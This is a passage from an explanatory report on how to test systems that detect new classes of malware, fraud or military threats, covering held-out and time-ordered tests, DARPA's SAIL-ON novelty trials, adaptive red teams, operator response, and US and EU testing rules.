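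The people harmed by waiting may also be different from those who benefit. A bank that lets a suspicious payment go through to learn more risks a customer's money. In electronic warfare, a crew that delays a countermeasure to protect a secret may be killed before it benefits from the delay. Delay is easier to justify when the defender can contain the harm in the meantime, for example by holding the money without yet telling the recipient why.

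Opponents can often observe the result themselves. A thief knows whether the money arrived, and a malware operator may notice that a program has stopped sending data. Hiding the response then achieves little, but the defender can still hide the reason for it. If a bank refuses a payment because the payment looks new, it can use the same message as for any other suspicious payment. The list of differences that helps an analyst would help the opponent even more, so it should stay inside the organization. Honest customers will therefore get a poorer explanation, and they will need a person they can ask to review the decision.

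The system can alert analysts to a new class immediately, while the organization decides separately when and how to make its response visible.

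## How is the recognition of new categories tested?

Testing a novelty detector requires classes it hasn't learned, and the result depends heavily on who chooses them. The table lists four kinds of test, from the least to the most realistic for a system that faces an opponent.

| Test | Source of the new classes | What a pass shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes | Known classes that testers remove from training | The detector flags classes like the removed ones | Change over time and hostile design |
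| Time order | Classes that appeared after the training period | The detector coped with what really happened in that period | Later periods, and opponents who react to this detector |
| Hidden novelties | A separate team that keeps them secret | The system coped without its developers knowing what was coming | Novelties aimed at this detector's weaknesses |
| Adaptive team | A team that sees the system's responses and tries again | This team failed with the knowledge and attempts it had | Opponents with more resources or different ideas |

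### Removing known classes from training

A held-out-class test, like those that Yang and colleagues ran on CADE, needs no new labels. Its difficulty depends on which classes the researcher removes. Tran and colleagues varied the difficulty by building two test sets of Android malware. One contains programs from new subgroups of the broad categories in the training data, and the other contains programs from entirely new categories. They measured how accurately classifiers label these programs, but the same division would suit a test of novelty warnings, since a detector may catch an entirely new category and miss a new subgroup.

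Developers who know the held-out classes can also tune the system to them. Researchers did this when they chose a radio classifier's threshold after seeing its results on the five "unknown" signals. A network pretrained on a large outside dataset may also have already learned from examples of the classes that the testers call new.

### Why thousands of samples may not be enough

Suppose a detector catches all eight held-out families in a test that includes 1,000 programs from each. Programs in one family tend to resemble one another, so a detector that catches one will probably catch many of the rest. To estimate how often it will miss a whole family, we therefore have to count the eight families rather than the 8,000 programs.

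Let m be the share of new families that the detector would miss. If the eight families are a random sample, the chance of catching all of them is (1 − m)⁸. That chance is 43 percent if m is 10 percent, and it falls to 5 percent if m is 31 percent. Catching all eight is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with missing up to 31 percent of new families. After n successes and no failures, the limit is

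m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested, all caught | Share of new families the detector might still miss |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testers should decide in advance what counts as catching a family, such as flagging at least 80 percent of its programs.

The uncertainty in FARM's 84 percent detection rate on Windows malware depends on whether we count programs or families. If the 4,000 test programs gave independent results, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point. But they came from only eight families, and FARM missed most of one, vobfus. Even if we count the other seven as caught, the result is compatible with missing up to 47 percent of new families.

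These limits also assume that future families will resemble the tested ones, and an opponent can prevent that by testing designs in private. Suppose a detector has passed the test with 59 families but would miss 5 percent of the families an opponent might design. If the opponent can try 20 unrelated designs on a copy of the detector, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An opponent who learns from each failure should do better.

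Testing on more classes therefore helps less when an opponent controls the data than when new categories arise naturally. Testers can compensate a little by including classes that closely resemble the known ones and by reporting the result for the worst class as well as the average.

### What to measure

AUROC covers all thresholds, including impractical ones. Suppose 100,000 ordinary programs and 10 from a new family arrive each day, and analysts can examine 50. Two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.99.

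Detector A's novelty scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary programs and one for new ones. Detector B gives its highest scores to 1 percent of the ordinary programs, perhaps unusual installers, and ranks the new family just below them.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 5% | 1% |
| False alarms a day at that setting | 5,000 | 1,000 |
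| New programs found in 50 daily reviews | about 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At 95 percent detection, one day's alerts from detector A would take the analysts 100 days to examine. Detector B has a lower false alarm rate at 95 percent detection, another common measure, but analysts who work down its list will see only installers. The detection rate within the review budget is more useful than either measure.

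"At 95 percent" can mean different things in different papers. Many image studies set the threshold to accept 95 percent of known inputs, then report the share of new inputs missed.

None of these measures shows whether known inputs get the right labels. Mahdavi and Carvalho distinguish between systems that only separate known inputs from new ones and systems that also tell the known classes apart. The second kind needs a measure that covers both tasks, because a system could have a perfect AUROC and still confuse ransomware with password stealers.

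One joint measure is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, at a threshold that lets through a given share of new inputs. In the first section's example of 100 programs, the system labeled 78 of 90 known programs correctly (87 percent) while letting through 4 of 10 new ones. Suppose a stricter threshold lets through only 1 new program but reduces the correct labels to 60, or 67 percent. Plotting such pairs for every threshold shows how many correct labels are lost with each gain in detection. A single overall accuracy may not show this tradeoff, and it also depends on the mix of inputs. The system in the example handled 84 of the 100 programs correctly, but with equal numbers of known and new programs, the same rates would give an accuracy of 73 percent.

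Testers can also calculate the cost of finding something new. If a review costs $20, detector A's 50 daily reviews cost $1,000 and find about five new programs, at $200 each. But when all five belong to one family, analysts may learn most of what they need from the first, so the cost per new family is probably more useful for planning. If 20 days of reviews turn up four new families, that cost is $5,000 per family.

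### Testing in time order

Many malware studies have used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) points out that a random split will probably put at least one member of every family in the training data. In real use, new families would be missing from that data. A random split also lets a classifier train on apps from December before it labels apps from the previous January.

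Researchers tested two malware classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. When the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91. When it trained on apps from 2014 and labeled apps from the next two years, its F1 was 0.58. MaMaDroid's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 259,230 apps covering five years. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47, and DeepDrebin's from 0.84 to 0.36.

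Both versions recommend three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match real use, which they estimate at about 10 percent for Android apps.

A test that breaks the second rule may measure whether a classifier can distinguish old apps from new ones, for example by detecting system functions that didn't exist earlier. This can distort the result in either direction. Drebin's F1 rose from 0.58 on the realistic test to 0.77 on the rule-breaking test in the first study, but fell from 0.47 to 0.30 in the second.

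Breaking the third rule can make a useless classifier look excellent. With 90 percent malware in both the training and test data, Drebin's F1 was 0.94 even when the test apps were newer than the training apps. But a program that labeled every app malicious would score 0.95 on the same test.

*TESSERACT* measures how well classifiers separate malware from harmless apps, not whether they flag new families, so its results are better evidence about the harm done by random splits than about novelty detection. *AURORA* later tested the warnings themselves in time order.

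A time-ordered test includes families that attackers actually released, along with the ordinary changes in known classes that cause false alarms. However, its labels depend on what antivirus products eventually recognized. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13 percent of the collection, and new malware could easily start out in that group. Antivirus verdicts also take about a year to settle, so the newest data has the least reliable labels. If no product ever recognizes a family, the test labels its members harmless and scores a classifier as correct for accepting them.

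*TESSERACT* also summarizes performance over time as one number, the area under the curve of monthly results. A classifier with a steady F1 of 0.6 gets the same number as one that falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.3, so anyone deciding when to retrain needs the whole curve.

### Novelties that the developers haven't seen

In a time-ordered test, the developers often know what happened during the test period and may have designed their system with it in mind. DARPA tried to prevent this in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty program (SAIL-ON), which ran from 2019 to 2023. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), ten teams built AI agents and six others designed the evaluations, with a firewall between the two groups.

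DARPA (2019) wanted an agent to recognize that the world had changed, work out how, adapt its response and update its model of the world. The program defined a novelty as a situation that violates an agent's stated or unstated assumptions about the world, which covers more than new classes. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final list of eight novelty types with chess, where a novelty might be a wider board, an opponent with a new opening strategy or captured pieces that return to the game.

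The evaluators built novelty generators for several games, including Monopoly and Angry Birds, and for recognizing images and human activities. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly version. In one example, the most expensive property, Boardwalk, gets its own color. A player normally has to own every property of a color before building houses on any of them, so the owner of Boardwalk can now build at once, and a good agent should notice this.

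A trial is a series of games. For example, the first nine of 40 games might follow the usual rules, and the rest would contain the novelty. The developers don't know when the change will come. The agent has to signal when it is confident that something has changed, which is easy if the game now has five dice but hard if one die is slightly biased.

The evaluators used a library of about 45 to 50 Monopoly novelties. They kept the generator secret but published another one for practice, and they released a few of the test novelties between evaluations. The developers therefore knew roughly what kinds of change to expect. An agent that detected all of 50 novelties could still miss up to 6 percent of similar ones, at 95 percent confidence. Kejriwal and Thomas add that the tests relied on good faith, because an agent might have detected a change from a quirk in the software rather than from the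 game.

### How quickly did the agents notice?

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- the share of trials in which the agent signaled a novelty after it appeared and not before
- the share of trials with at least one false alarm before the novelty appeared
- the average delay between the novelty's appearance and the agent's signal.

The average delay includes only correctly detected trials, so it can make a poor detector look fast. An agent that notices 10 of 100 novelties, each after two games, has a shorter average delay than one that notices 90 of them after eight games.

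The second measure depends on how many games the agent plays before the novelty appears. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent in each game, the agent will raise at least one false alarm in 26 percent of trials when the novelty appears after 30 games, and in 63 percent when it appears after 100.

Holder and colleagues' overview draws lessons from the program but gives no overall scores. One team published its Monopoly results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). An independent evaluator ran the trials, each with 100 games against three simple opponents. The table shows the results for the novelties rated hard.

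| Type of novelty | Detection: this team | Detection: best rival | Games won: this team | Games won: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class of object | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attribute, such as a color or price | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed representation, such as a rearranged board | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The team's agent won 76 percent of games with no novelty. For new classes, the closest match to open-set recognition, the agent's detection rate was only 40 to 48 percent across the three difficulty levels, compared with 75 to 90 percent for changed attributes.

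Detecting a novelty turned out to be quite separate from coping with it. The agent detected less than a third of the hard changes in representation, yet it won more games than usual. It detected hard new classes twice as often as its best rival but won fewer games. Holder and colleagues likewise found that performance after a change didn't depend directly on accurate detection, because some agents used methods that the change didn't affect. Agents that could describe a novelty weren't significantly better at adapting to it.

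This finding may not carry over to security. A malware classifier can handle a new family by labeling it malicious, but analysts may still need to know that it is new. Holder and colleagues also distinguish games, where an agent can experiment and see the results, from perception tasks such as image recognition, where someone must supply labels. Malware and fraud classifiers mostly need supplied labels too.

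Researchers in the program found no clear way to predict how hard a novelty would be. In Monopoly, the agent won 75 percent of games with "easy" changes in representation, 78 percent with "medium" ones and 82 percent with "hard" ones. Secrecy also made results hard for outside reviewers to verify, although Holder and colleagues consider it essential.

According to Holder and colleagues, people were still better than the AI agents at handling the physical novelties in *NovPhy* (2023), a test based on a version of Angry Birds. Those agents date from the SAIL-ON period, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

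SAIL-ON also had a military scenario. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scored 1 for completing its mission, 0.5 for detecting the novelty and aborting, and 0 for failing. To maximize its average score, an agent that has detected a novelty should continue whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 50 percent. Failure could mean friendly casualties, so a commander might want much better odds. A lower score for failure would make the winning agents more cautious. If failure scored −4 instead of 0, an agent should continue only above 90 percent.

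### Letting the opponent respond

In the Monopoly trials, a novelty stayed the same, or varied at random in a fixed way, until the trial ended. A real opponent would watch what the system did and try something else. Biggio and colleagues argue that cross-validation can't measure security against such an opponent, because it assumes that future data will resemble past data. They propose simulating attacks before deployment, based on explicit assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

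The attackers' goal for a new malware family might be to get the program accepted as harmless or to overload the reviewers. They might know only whether the defender blocked each program, or they might also know its novelty score. Their capability includes how many attempts they can make and which features they can change without breaking the program.

An adaptive test on an isolated copy of the system could then run as follows:

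1. A separate team creates inputs from a new class, and the testers mix them with ordinary ones.
2. The system responds as it would in real use.
3. The team sees only what the assumed opponent would see, revises its inputs and tries again.
4. The test ends when the team has used its agreed time or number of attempts.

Suppose the team sends ten inputs in each of three rounds, and the system catches nine, then six, then one. The average detection rate is 53 percent, but a real opponent would keep sending the kind of input used in the last round. The testers should report each round's result and how many attempts the team needed before its first success. They should also count false alarms on ordinary inputs, because a system that flags everything could otherwise pass.

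The test should include the defender's updates if they would happen in real use. With updates, a detector that would otherwise fail in the third round may do better if analysts have studied the inputs caught in the first, or worse if the attacking team has managed to influence its retraining.

An opponent searching for weaknesses can find some that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Holder and colleagues mention the "cyclic" attacks on Go-playing programs, a strategy that defeats AI systems stronger than nearly any human player. Years of games against ordinary opponents had shown little sign of this weakness. But a test team that finds no weakness may not have thought of the right attack. Using several teams with different backgrounds reduces this risk, but passing the test still doesn't establish a detection rate for future opponents.

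### Testing the people too

A correct alert prevents harm only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts in time. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of inputs from a new class. Operators notice 80 percent of those alerts, correctly understand 75 percent of the ones they notice, and act in time on 70 percent of the ones they understand. Together, the detector and operators succeed in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 38 percent, of cases. Raising the detection rate to 99 percent would increase this only to 42 percent. Getting operators to act in time on 90 percent of the alerts they understand would increase it to 49 percent.

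To measure these steps, testers can plant harmless examples of a new class in a normal shift without telling the operators when. They can check a log to see whether and when the operators opened the alert. To test understanding, they can ask the operators what they think the object is and what they expect it to do next. They can then compare when the operators acted with a deadline set in advance. If crews have 20 seconds to respond to a radar, the average response time could be 12 seconds even though a quarter of crews take 30 and miss the deadline.

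Some shifts should contain no planted examples, and others should contain inputs that look strange but are ordinary. Otherwise, operators may learn to assume that every odd event during a test was planted. The testers also need a comparison without the alert, because experienced operators might have noticed the new class anyway.

The sampling problem applies to people as well as classes. If 20 operators each see ten alerts about one new malware family, the test has 200 responses but only 20 operators and one new class. The laboratory studies of alerts covered parts of this process, but mostly used volunteers doing short tasks. A test of working analysts should last long enough for boredom and a backlog of alerts to have an effect.

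### What official rules require

Directive 3000.09, the main US military policy on autonomous weapons, was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an engagement as its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator.

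The first requirement resembles a test with an adaptive team, and the second is a form of abstention. The original 2012 directive also covered unfamiliar inputs, listing decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the directive doesn't specify how many unfamiliar classes a test must include or how many the system may miss. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

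The directive also may not cover every system that recognizes threats. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the directive applies the term "autonomous weapon system" to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A radar warning receiver that only informs a crew doesn't fit that description by itself. CSIS argues for extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons.

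On June 5, 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed it, so the requirements above are those of the 2023 version. The memorandum calls for AI systems whose results people can monitor and correct, according to CSIS. It also requires tests of security and reliability, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A system could pass a reliability test made up entirely of familiar inputs, so much depends on how the military carries out these general requirements.

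Financial rules in the European Union come closer to requiring adaptive tests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity on their computer systems, and to test those mechanisms regularly. Firms that regulators select, generally the most important ones, must also have specialists imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. These exercises can show whether a bank's staff notice an unfamiliar intrusion and respond in time. They may not show whether the bank's fraud classifier would recognize a new kind of scam, because a scammer can deceive a customer into sending money without breaking into the bank's systems.
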